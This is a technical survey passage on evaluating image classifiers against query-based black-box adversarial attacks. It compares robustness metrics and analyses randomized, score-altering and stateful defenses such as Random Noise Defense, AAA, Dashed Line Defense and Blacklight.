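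They found that the ranking of defenses often depended on the settings. TRADES, for example, did better than standard adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 but worse at 0.15. This reversal matters little in practice, because 0.15 is about 38 of 255 brightness levels, almost five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.

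The benchmark included two decision-based attacks, the Boundary Attack and an evolutionary one, both under ℓ2 with their published default settings. Randomized defenses held up best against them. One of these defenses, RSE, adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. Against score-based attacks on CIFAR-10, RSE kept 79.7% accuracy under an attack called NES but only 48.6% under another, and a white-box attack that averaged out the noise reduced it to 23.5%. Its good curve against decision-based attacks may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to a strong defense, a problem that plotting the full curve does not correct.

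### Adversarial Frontiers and its index

The largest recent study of changing ranks is *Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026). They attacked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defenses with 1,000 images per model, measuring distance in ℓ2, ℓ∞, ℓ1 (the sum of all changes) and ℓ0 (the number of values changed). They built sets of minimum-distance attacks with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, using 17 of the models to choose the attacks and the other 13 to check them. A "query" in this study is one forward or one backward pass through the network, and the backward passes need the model's weights.

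To measure how stable rankings are, Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. These counts may overstate the practical problem, since a difference of a few images can change a rank, and models bunch together where most of them score close to zero. But some of the instability is real and matters. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, model C4 kept 67.9% accuracy and model C6 kept 66.7%, but C6 was clearly ahead over the whole curve.

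Their replacement for the single ε is the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they find the model in the pool with the largest smallest distance, the one that is hardest to fool on that image. These best distances define the curve of an imaginary ideal defense, the defense frontier. Then

DOI = (area under the model's robustness curve) / (area under the frontier's curve),

with both areas running from ε = 0 to the budget at which the frontier falls to zero. A DOI of 100% would mean that no other model in the pool did better on any image. C6 scores 87.7% and C4 scores 83.8% under ℓ∞. The ranking barely changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries.

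The index also shows that a model's robustness can be limited to the type of attack it was trained against. C6, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ and 16th under ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks first under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ∞.

The DOI ranks defenses in the same order as their mean distances. In a robustness curve over n images, each image adds a strip of height 1/n that runs from zero to its own distance d(x), so the area under the full curve is the mean distance. The DOI's range covers every distance, so it includes this full area, and its denominator is the same for all models in the pool. In the ten-image example, if the images are in the same order in both lists, the frontier's mean distance is 0.98, and the DOI is 68% for A and 90% for B.

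To avoid choosing an ε, the index gives equal weight to every ε up to the largest distance in the pool, including budgets that would visibly spoil the image. A lower limit can reverse the result. Up to ε = 1.0, the area is 0.67 for A and 0.63 for B, and their areas are equal at a limit of 1.1. The score also depends on the pool. If a third defense with a distance of 1.5 on every image joined A and B, their DOIs would fall to 42% and 56% although neither had changed. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and have released a fixed pool of models for later comparisons.

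They also state that their attacks are all white-box and gradient-based, so the results are unreliable for defenses that hide gradients. They tested no label-only attacks, but the index needs only one distance per image, so an evaluator could calculate it from HopSkipJump or RayS results at a stated Q.

One of their practical suggestions would also help with decision-based tests that need many queries. More queries can only lower a defense's curve, so if a new defense after 4,000 queries is already below an established one after 12,000, the evaluator can stop. This settles the comparison with the established defense's measured curve, but it doesn't prove that the new defense is truly weaker, since a better attack might lower the established defense's curve too.

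### Median and mean distance

Guo and colleagues reported PredCoin's results as median distances. Median distance doesn't require choosing an ε, so it suits attacks that search for the smallest change. Carlini and colleagues recommend either the median or the mean when the attack has no limit on distance.

The median is still a single point on the robustness curve. Accuracy at ε shows how many images survive at a chosen distance, and the median shows the distance at which about half survive. The rest of the curve can change without affecting the median. B's median would stay at 0.65 if its four largest distances rose to 100 or its four smallest fell to zero. A model that misclassifies more than half of its unaltered images has a median of zero, however robust it is on the rest.

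In the tests by Dong and colleagues, median distance and accuracy under BIM rank two defenses differently. RSE had the larger median distance, 0.018 against 0.016 for Convex, a network trained with a provable robustness bound. At ε = 8/255, Convex kept 34.3% accuracy and RSE 23.5%. Convex lost fewer images as ε grew, but it also started from a lower clean accuracy, 66.3% compared with 86.1% for RSE.

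A median or mean also changes if the evaluator leaves out images the model misclassified before the attack. A's mean distance rises from 0.67 over all ten images to 0.84 over the eight it classified correctly, nearly level with B's 0.88.

The mean uses every image, but a few images with large distances can dominate it. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar measure, the average distance within which a defense can prove its answer correct. The defense, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The more copies it classifies, the larger the distance it can prove.

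Sun and colleagues show that a classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, because noise never changes its answer. In one example, half the images belong to each of two classes, and the constant classifier is compared with one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly. With 50 copies per image, the constant classifier has the larger average, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies its average is smaller, 0.750 against 0.756, and with 200 it is larger again, 0.913 against 0.909.

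The same problem arises in a decision-based test. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of images, and no attack can find an adversarial example for those images. The evaluator has to assign some distance to these failed attacks, and the mean distance depends on that choice. The median distance would be zero and accuracy would be 10% at every ε, and both correctly show that the classifier is useless.

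A weak attack also inflates the mean distance more than it inflates accuracy under attack. *RayS* reports the average ℓ∞ distance for the standard adversarially trained model as 0.038 under RayS, 0.060 under HopSkipJump and 0.202 under Sign-OPT. The Sign-OPT distance is more than five times the RayS distance, but the accuracy under Sign-OPT (85.1%) is only 1.6 times the accuracy under RayS (54.0%). When an attack gets stuck far from the original image, it adds a large distance to the mean but only one surviving image to the accuracy.

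### Curves over ε and Q

A robustness curve gives the accuracy at every ε, as well as the median and mean perturbation size. It also allows checks that a single number does not, because the curve should start at the clean accuracy, never rise, and eventually reach zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid gray, so if a model still beats random guessing at that budget, the attack is broken.

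The curve over Q shows whether the attack had stopped making progress. For the five defenses in *RayS*, both accuracy and average distance stopped falling after about 10,000 queries, which makes the 40,000-query results more trustworthy. Dong and colleagues also use this curve to compare how long defenses resist the attack when all of them end at zero accuracy.

When two defenses' curves cross, they do not show which defense is better, and a curve over ε at one Q can look quite different at another. Curves are also hard to reuse. Dong and colleagues plot their decision-based results without a table, so later researchers can only estimate the values by eye. Publishing d(x) for each image, 1,000 numbers for a typical test, would let anyone calculate every measure here except the number of queries, which needs a second column.

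### Queries needed

Many papers report the average number of queries per success. This measures the attacker's effort, but it leaves out the images on which the attack failed, which are usually the hardest to attack.

In the *RayS* experiments on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.9% of images and RayS on 99.8%. HopSkipJump needed a median of 183 queries per success and RayS needed 296, but these medians exclude failed attacks. Counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries gives averages of about 8,160 for HopSkipJump and 590 for RayS.

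The same bias can make a good defense look easy to attack. If the defense protects all but a few images close to the boundary, the attack breaks only those, using few queries. Counting each failure as Q queries avoids this, but the result then depends on Q. A better summary is the number of queries the attack needs to break half of all images, or "more than Q" if it doesn't break half within Q queries.

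### Gain over the undefended model

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, measure a defense by the difference it makes:

gain = (accuracy of the defended model) − (accuracy of the undefended model), both under the same attack.

This builds the undefended baseline into the measure. They tested nine published defenses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, building almost all of them on the same type of network. They used transfer attacks, and in the main tests they trained the substitute model on labels returned by the defense. They left out attacks that rely only on queries because a little randomness can stop such attacks, so their results don't directly show how the defenses perform against decision-based attacks. The same measure can be used for those attacks without changes.

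Against the strongest attacker, who has all the training data, seven of the nine defenses gained less than 25 percentage points of accuracy on each dataset. Some did worse than no defense. The largest gains came with lower accuracy on clean images. The biggest version of BUZz, which accepts a label only if eight networks agree on it, gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under one attack but lost 17.1 points on clean images.

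Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of all inputs are attacks of this kind and every mistake costs the same, the defense helps when

66.7 × q > 17.1 × (1 − q),

which means q above about 20%. Few services face attacks on a fifth of their inputs. A service where one successful attack is far more costly than an ordinary mistake could still reasonably accept the loss.

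The largest possible gain depends on the attack. If an attack leaves the undefended model with 85% accuracy, even a perfect defense can gain at most 15 points, so it would fall into the "marginal" group below 25. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that 10 points may be good in such a case, but their headline count uses the fixed 25-point threshold. Reports should therefore always give the defended and undefended accuracies alongside the gain.

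### When a single number is fair

Despite these problems, there is a strong argument for using accuracy under attack at a fixed ε. It measures the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image by at most ε. Neither a median distance nor a DOI of 84% gives that share. Readers can understand the measure without training, and two groups that use the same ε can compare their results directly.

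Public leaderboards depend on accuracy under attack being comparable across models. Croce and colleagues fix ε for each dataset at a value meant to leave the true label unchanged, and run the same attacks on every model themselves. The scores are comparable partly because the leaderboard excludes models that no standard attack tests reliably: randomized models, models whose gradients are zero, and models that solve an optimization problem for each input.

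The choice of ε is still disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images, and that the attack would almost never succeed in practice. This is a good reason to report a smaller budget as well, but a weaker reason to abandon the standard one, because an attacker who knows about the detector would try to avoid it.

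The details a leaderboard reports alongside a score matter as much as the score. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 page lists clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, a warning flag for doubtful evaluations, and whether the model used extra training data. One entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to an existing robust network and keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest among the top entries. An attack adapted to that operation reduces its accuracy to 73.10%, so it ranks second instead of first, behind a network whose AutoAttack accuracy and lowest accuracy are both 73.71%.

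In a decision-based test, reporting a single accuracy is fair if the evaluator chose ε and Q before seeing the results, based on a stated threat or the dataset's usual values, and tested every defense on the same images with the same attacks. The accuracy should also be well above zero and well below clean accuracy, or the test can't distinguish the defenses. If two defenses' accuracy curves cross near the chosen ε, a claim that one is "more robust" needs to include that ε.

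Alongside accuracy under attack, a paper should report the clean accuracy, the undefended model's accuracy under the same attack, and the defended model's accuracy at half and twice the chosen ε and at a larger Q. If a defense can refuse to answer, the paper should also report the share of ordinary images it refuses. For a stateful defense, it should report the attacker's cumulative success over restarts. For A, with ε = 0.5 as the chosen budget, the paper would report 80% clean accuracy and accuracy under attack of 80% at ε = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 0% at 1.0. Readers would then know to ask what happens between 0.5 and 1.0.

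## Defenses that randomize or distort the answers

Randomized and score-altering defenses answer every query but make the answers less useful to an attacker. Of the two, only randomized defenses can slow down an attacker who sees just the labels.

### Noise in the input and inside the network

The standard randomized defense is Random Noise Defense, which Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image before each prediction:

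answer to query x = model(x + νv),

where v is a new set of standard normal random numbers for every call and ν sets the typical change to each pixel value. The defense needs no retraining and no extra predictions. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed nearly the same defense at about the same time. They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reported that even small noise neutralizes most query-based attacks at almost no cost in clean accuracy.

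Qin and colleagues are more cautious about small noise. Their analysis shows that the protection depends on the ratio ν/μ, where μ is the size of the changes the attacker makes when probing the model. When both were 0.01, a score-based attack called NES still succeeded on almost every image. They argue that earlier tests overrated small noise because the attacker never tried larger probes. Raising ν lowers clean accuracy, which at ν = 0.02 fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 74.9% to 73.0% on an ImageNet one.

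Their analysis and main tests cover score-based attacks, but the same ratio explains why HopSkipJump does so badly against noise. At an ℓ2 distance of 3 from a CIFAR-10 original, its probes change a typical pixel value by about 0.00002. Noise of 0.02 is about 1,000 times larger, so the returned label depends almost entirely on the noise rather than on the probe's direction.

A defense can also add noise to the outputs of the network's internal layers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies this defense against score-based and decision-based attacks. Attackers can weaken it by sending each image 5 or 10 times and averaging the scores, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT helped attackers even when the total number of queries stayed the same, but feature noise still protected better than the other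 randomized defenses in that comparison.

Dashtbani and colleagues later found little difference between feature noise and input noise once the attacker averages over repeated queries. They ran 1,000 steps of the score-based Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network. With ten queries per step instead of one, the success rate rose from 58.9% to 71.6% against feature noise and from 57.0% to 74.2% against input noise of 0.02.

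### How one wrong label spoils a binary search

Suppose HopSkipJump searches the line from the original image, at position 0, to a misclassified image, at position 1. If the boundary lies at 0.30, the first query, at 0.50, should fool the model, and the search should continue between 0 and 0.50.

Suppose a decision-based attack runs a binary search between the original image, at 0, and a misclassified image, at 1, and the decision boundary is at 0.30. The first query, at 0.50, should return a wrong label. If noise makes the model return the correct label instead, the search continues between 0.50 and 1, where there is no boundary. Every later query in that interval fools the model, so the search settles at 0.50, well inside the wrong-label region. The attack's image is then 67% farther from the original than it should be, and probes around it all return the same answer.

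The opposite mistake can happen at the second query, at 0.25, which should return the correct label. If it returns a wrong one, the search continues between 0 and 0.25 and settles on the image at 0.25, which the model normally classifies correctly.

On CIFAR-10 the search takes 18 queries. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of no mistakes is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured the effect by replacing a share of an MNIST network's labels with other labels chosen at random. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so smaller numbers mean a stronger attack.

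| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 calls | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Replacing 5% of labels makes HopSkipJump's perturbations almost four times as large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write that replacing labels breaks the attack even when the attacker takes a majority vote over three calls, but their numbers support this only weakly. The vote cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7%, and the perturbations are then nearly back to their normal size. At a 10% error rate, the vote still leaves 2.8% of answers wrong, and the perturbations are roughly twice their normal size.

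### How PopSkipJump handles random answers

PopSkipJump keeps HopSkipJump's three steps and changes how it spends queries on them. It assumes that the probability of getting the original label rises along the search line in an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = ε₀ + (1 − 2ε₀) σ(s(x − z)).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve and ε₀ is a noise level that applies everywhere on the line (not the perturbation budget ε). A model that always gives the same answer to the same input has ε₀ = 0 and an infinitely steep curve.

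1. The attack begins with all values of z, s and ε₀ equally likely. It sends each query to the point where the answer should tell it most about the three values, then updates their probabilities. One wrong label shifts the estimate a little and never rules out half of the line.
2. About every ten queries, it calculates how many probes the next step would need given what it now knows. It stops searching when ten more search queries would save no more than ten probes.
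3. It sends enough probes for its estimate of the boundary's direction to be as accurate, on average, as HopSkipJump's would be on a model without noise.
4. It steps in that direction without checking whether the new image fools the model, because a reliable check would need many calls.

PopSkipJump also places its probes much farther out than HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump uses a radius equal to the current distance divided by d, the number of values in the image, while PopSkipJump multiplies the distance by √d/100. On CIFAR-10, this makes PopSkipJump's radius about 1,700 times larger. At an ℓ2 distance of 3, its probes change each pixel value by about 0.03, which is comparable to the defender's noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked that HopSkipJump performs about as well with a larger radius on models without noise.

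The PopSkipJump paper tests its attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against four sources of randomness: noise added to the input, random cropping and resizing, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), and drawing the label at random according to the model's scores. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump's adversarial images were about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump finds on the same network without randomness. The paper concludes that the randomized defenses it tested offer "almost no extra robustness" against decision-based attacks.

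That conclusion assumes the attacker can make enough queries. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump may need a million queries per image, which would cost $1,000 at a dollar per 1,000 calls. A company that limits accounts to 1,000 queries a day could reasonably regard that requirement as protection.

### What repetition costs

An attacker without PopSkipJump can send each query several times and take the majority label. If the true label comes back with probability p, and the attacker only distinguishes it from all other labels, the number of repeats n needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time is approximately

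n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

For p = 0.6 this gives 2.7 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 65.

| True label comes back | Repeats for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 75% | 9 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 51% | about 6,800 |

With 65 repeats per answer, HopSkipJump's first round on CIFAR-10 grows from about 120 queries to about 7,800, so a budget of 10,000 queries covers one round instead of the 26 or so it covers without noise. If every answer is this noisy, even 65 repeats are too few for the binary search, because it uses 18 answers, and 18 answers that are each 95% reliable are all correct only 40% of the time. Getting the whole search right 95% of the time would take about 185 repeats per answer, or more than 3,000 queries for the search.

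The bottom rows of the table show why majority voting works poorly for this attack. The search moves toward the point where the two labels are equally likely, and the number of repeated queries each vote needs grows without limit as it gets closer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump with majority voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distance. Much of that gap came from HopSkipJump's tiny probes, and voting did far better when they used PopSkipJump's probe radius.

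Noise affects the probes less than the binary search, because errors average out over many directions. By the formula given earlier for random answers, the attack needs 1/(1 − 2 × 0.4)² = 25 times as many probes when 40% of answers are wrong, which takes far fewer queries than repeating each probe 65 times.

A 10,000-query test of such a defense is therefore roughly equivalent to a 400-query test of the same model without it. Before reporting accuracy under attack for a randomized defense, an evaluator should measure how often labels flip near the boundary and increase Q by the matching factor.

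### What counts as a successful attack

If a randomized model mislabels one unaltered photograph on 1% of calls, the chance that 1,000 calls all return the correct label is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. An attacker who resubmits the same photograph 1,000 times will therefore almost surely see a wrong label. If the evaluator records a success at the first wrong label, a long enough attack will appear to succeed on nearly every image, and the model will look far weaker than it is.

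The evaluator should send the attack's final image to the model many more times, say 100. Answers collected during the attack don't count, since the attack may have kept that image only because of one lucky answer. It is sensible to count the attack as successful if more than half of the new answers are wrong. The evaluator should also send the unaltered image 100 times and report the share of wrong answers for both, so that readers can see how many errors the defense causes by itself. With 100 calls, the margin of error for an image near the 50% line is about 10 points, so the evaluator should test such images with more calls.

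Requiring an altered image to fool the model on half of calls is too strict if the attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. An image that fools the model on 20% of calls will fool it at least once in three tries 49% of the time. A test for that situation should state the number of tries and give the unaltered image the same number.

The choice of rule is especially important for PopSkipJump, because the attack returns images close to the point where the two labels are equally likely, and some of them lie slightly on the correct side. To compare noise levels, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues moved each result to the exact tie point, using access to the model that a real attacker wouldn't have, and measured the distance from there. They argue that accuracy under attack is unsuitable for this comparison because the curves for different noise levels already differ at a perturbation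 of zero. Their method is a fair way to compare attacks, but it leaves out the defense's errors on ordinary images, which also affect users.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a different kind of model. It attacks Jev, a language model that chooses from a fixed set of answers and does not always give the same answer to the same question. The benchmark sends each clean and each attacked question three times. A question is eligible if at least two clean answers are correct, and the attack succeeds if at least two attacked answers are wrong. Repeated clean questions gave 4 wrong answers in 2,388 calls (0.17%), so random variation in Jev's answers can't explain the attacks' 46.3% success rate.

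Three calls are enough there because the model is nearly consistent, but they are too few for a heavily randomized image classifier. An image that such a classifier gets wrong on 30% of calls would count as a successful attack 22% of the time.

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, defended adversarially trained models by randomly cropping and resizing, or slightly rotating, each image. The defended model chose its label by a vote over 10 or 50 transformed copies. When it used a single copy, cropping left a CIFAR-10 model with 26.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 36.1% for the same model without randomness. This is probably because the evaluation checked for a wrong label at every step of a long attack, which gave the random model thousands of chances to misclassify the image.

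Ali and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that used its whole budget and then judged the final image by a vote over 100 transformations. On a different CIFAR-10 model, accuracy with cropping was 62.8% under this rule and 53.5% under the step-by-step rule, which used a vote over 10 copies. With random noise, it was 54.3% and 53.5%. The two versions came from different software, so the rule may not explain all of the difference.

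### Two tests of randomized defenses

Ali and colleagues use unusually large budgets of 100,000 and 500,000 queries per image. The smaller budget consists of 10,000 attack steps with each query repeated 10 times. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the adversarially trained model kept 9.8% accuracy without randomness, 18.1% with random noise and 27.5% with random cropping. Those gains are substantial given the number of queries, but the attack was Square Attack, which uses the model's output scores. Ali and colleagues say that it beats decision-based attacks on defenses of this type, but they give no figures for a label-only attack, so their comparison doesn't show how many queries one would need.

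*Closing the Gap* uses label-only attacks. On CIFAR-10, Random Noise Defense with noise of 0.07 raised accuracy under PopSkipJump by almost 13 points, to about 60%, but lowered clean accuracy by almost 30 points, to about 65%. This is a poor setting, since noise of 0.05 in the same paper kept 71% under attack and 82% on clean images.

*Closing the Gap* proposes adding noise only when the model's confidence in its top label falls below a threshold. An attacker has to search near the boundary, where two labels have about equal confidence, so neither can be much above one half. Most ordinary images get high confidence and so avoid the noise. With noise of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.8, the model had 94% clean accuracy and 59% accuracy under attack. Constant noise of 0.07 gave almost the same accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was 29 points lower.

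A fairer comparison holds clean accuracy fixed. Constant noise of 0.02 also kept 94% accuracy on clean images, with 53% under attack. The best threshold at that noise level raised accuracy under attack to 62%. That nine-point gain was measured on 100 images, where a single accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. At about 91% clean accuracy, an adversarially trained model kept 83% under PopSkipJump, while random cropping with a threshold kept 43%.

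The attack was probably too weak for the test to be conclusive. The test allowed an ℓ2 change of 3, six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and 20,000 queries. If noise of 0.07 raised accuracy under attack by 13 points to 60%, then accuracy was about 47% with no defense. Yet Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump reached a median distance of only 0.13 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network after 20,000 queries, so nearly every attack should succeed at a distance of 3.

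On ImageNet, 97% of images survived PopSkipJump on the undefended network, with an ℓ2 budget of 21 and 40,000 queries, so no defense can show a meaningful gain. On the same network, 61% of images survived SurFree, a decision-based attack that relies on the geometry of the boundary. *Closing the Gap* ran SurFree only against JPEG compression, which is deterministic, because randomness easily defeats SurFree. Those results are erratic. At one compression setting on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack moved between 36% and 83% as the threshold changed, with no clear pattern.

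Evaluating a randomized defense requires an attack that tolerates noise, such as PopSkipJump. An evaluator should first run PopSkipJump on the undefended network and check that its results come close to HopSkipJump's. If they don't, its failure against the defense is weak evidence that the defense works.

Some defenders take a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input to recover clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues point out that this burdens the defender and may give the attacker a more accurate picture of the model. A defender who averages 65 copies per query reduces noise that the attacker would otherwise have to average out by repeating queries.

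### Defenses that change the scores and keep the label

Score-based attacks usually try to shrink the margin, the difference between the model's top score and the runner-up's, and succeed when it falls below zero. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) adjusts the scores after the model's prediction so that the margin appears to move the wrong way.

In its simplest version, AAA-linear, the displayed margin is

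2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where L is the true margin, τ is the length of an interval and ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who has made real progress sees the margin go up and discards the change. Larger drops, from one interval to the next, still show up as drops, so the scores stay roughly informative for ordinary users.

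An attacker who knows this can look for changes that increase the displayed margin. AAA-sine makes the displayed margin follow a wavy curve that slopes the right way in some places and the wrong way in others. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, overcame much of this defense with a small change to Square Attack. The modified attack reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for a set number of steps. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using a RegNet-Y network, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries.

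| Version of Square Attack | No defense | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1 | 79.9 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 6.9 | 17.5 | 41.5 | 77.7 |
| Sometimes accepts a worse change | 61.5 | 68.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 |

Reversing direction reduced AAA-sine's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues independently report a larger effect from the same idea, which they call the Pendulum attack. It raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4% on a CIFAR-10 network protected by AAA-sine, although successful attacks needed an average of 2,946 queries, up from 115.

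Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues propose as a replacement, cuts each interval of margins into narrow strips. As the true margin falls, the displayed margin falls in every other strip and rises in the rest. An attacker can't tell which strip an image is in, so neither a rise nor a fall in the displayed margin is a reliable guide. The defense's lowest accuracy in the table is 66.3%, against the attack that sometimes accepts a worse change. The undefended network keeps 61.5% accuracy against the same attack, so the 66.3% is mostly a sign of a weak attack, although Fu and colleagues treat it as the worst case.

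Random Logit Scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues published in July 2026, multiplies all the model's raw scores by one random positive number per query, which leaves their order unchanged. It cut Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 100% to 43%.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a defense without randomness. It calculates which way an attacker would need to move the image, then adjusts the returned probabilities, up to a total limit, to point the attacker in a different direction. On a CIFAR-10 network, the defense reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries.

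Javeri and colleagues also tried the Pendulum attack and averaging over repeated queries on an ImageNet model. The better of the two succeeded on 30.1% of images against their own defense and 40.5% against AAA. But ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% against their defense on that model, so the adapted attacks were weaker than the standard one. With only 1,000 queries, an attack that repeats each query ten times can take 100 steps.

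### Why these defenses do nothing against label-only attacks

Fu and colleagues state that Dashed Line Defense "neither helps nor harms" when the attacker reads only labels, because it doesn't move the decision boundary. If a defense never changes a label, HopSkipJump run with the same random seed sends the same queries and gets the same answers with or without it. This gives evaluators a quick check for label changes. If accuracy under a label-only attack differs between same-seed runs with and without the defense, the defense is changing some labels. Javeri and colleagues measured a drop in clean accuracy of 0.1 to 0.3 points for AAA on two of their three networks, so it may change some labels in practice.

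*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA, 2022) answers this objection by reporting that a decision-based attack was too weak to matter at 2,500 queries. The argument is reasonable in principle, since a defense that forces attackers to use a method 100 times slower provides some protection.

The AAA paper's claim doesn't hold for untargeted attacks on ordinary networks. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier, RayS, published two years before AAA, broke about nine in ten images on an undefended ResNet-50 within 1,000 queries. An attacker facing AAA could ignore the scores and do the same, and the 61.7% accuracy under Square Attack doesn't measure robustness to that attacker. HopSkipJump broke only about one image in five, so an evaluator who tried no other label-only attack would have agreed with the AAA paper.

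The reply is stronger for adversarially trained models and for targeted attacks on ImageNet, where the label-only attacks described earlier failed far more often. It is weaker for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where GuidedRay fooled an undefended network on more than two-thirds of images with 3,000 queries, close to the query limit in the AAA paper.

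## Stateful defenses: when the system watches the queries

Randomized and score-altering defenses treat each query on its own. A stateful defense also compares each query with earlier ones, because attacks send many near-identical queries, which honest users rarely do. An evaluator therefore has to test the classifier, the memory of past queries and the response to suspicious ones, and a single accuracy figure can't describe all three.

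### How Blacklight recognizes an attack

Blacklight compares image fingerprints instead of whole images, because comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel would take 23 minutes (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022). The method has four steps.

1. Add a secret random offset to each pixel value and round the result coarsely, in steps of 50 brightness levels.
2. Write the rounded values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
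3. Convert each window into a number with a secure one-way hash, a function that is practically impossible to reverse. Keep the top 50 numbers as the fingerprint.
4. Compare the fingerprint with those of all earlier queries, and flag the new query if it shares more than 25 numbers with any one of them.

Two nearly identical images share most of their windows, so their fingerprints match. The rounding also removes nearly all the tiny differences between HopSkipJump's probes. With a million stored fingerprints, the check takes 4 to 8 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

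### Measuring a detector

Four measures describe how well a detector works.

- The detection rate is the share of attacks in which the system flags at least one query before the attack succeeds.
- Coverage is the share of an attack's queries that the system flags.
- Queries to first detection is the number of attack queries the model answers before the first flag.
- The false alarm rate is the share of honest queries that the system flags.

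Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with up to 100,000 queries each. The attacks had an ℓ2 budget of about 2.8 on CIFAR-10, compared with the usual 0.5. Blacklight's detection rate was 100% in every test below, and no attack succeeded when it rejected flagged queries.

| Attack | Dataset | Success with no defense | Average queries with no defense | Coverage | Queries to first detection |
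|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | GTSRB | 95% | 10,392 | 98.2% | 5 |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1,205 | 97.1% | 7 |
| SurFree | GTSRB | 98% | 9,192 | 98.3% | 8 |
| SurFree | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1,396 | 96.8% | 8 |
| Boundary Attack | GTSRB | 37% | 76,643 | 64.3% | 22 |
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 6,082 | 64.4% | 25 |

A defense can detect every attack and still fail to stop any of them if it catches too few of the queries. An earlier version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares its system with Stateful Detection, the first defense of this kind. Both detected every HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10, but Stateful Detection cleared its record after each flag and caught only 1.7% of the attack queries, so an attacker who continued after each flag succeeded on every image. Blacklight caught 96.4% of the queries and stopped all the attacks.

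Blacklight's false alarm rate was below 0.1% on the datasets' test images, 0.37% on a million ImageNet training images and 1.74% on frames from videos of celebrities. Li and colleagues removed 33,227 video frames that were exact copies of others before measuring the video rate. If those counted as false alarms, the rate would be about 7%. A service could avoid most of these alarms by returning its stored answer when it receives an identical image. This gives an attacker no new information if the model always gives the same answer to the same image.

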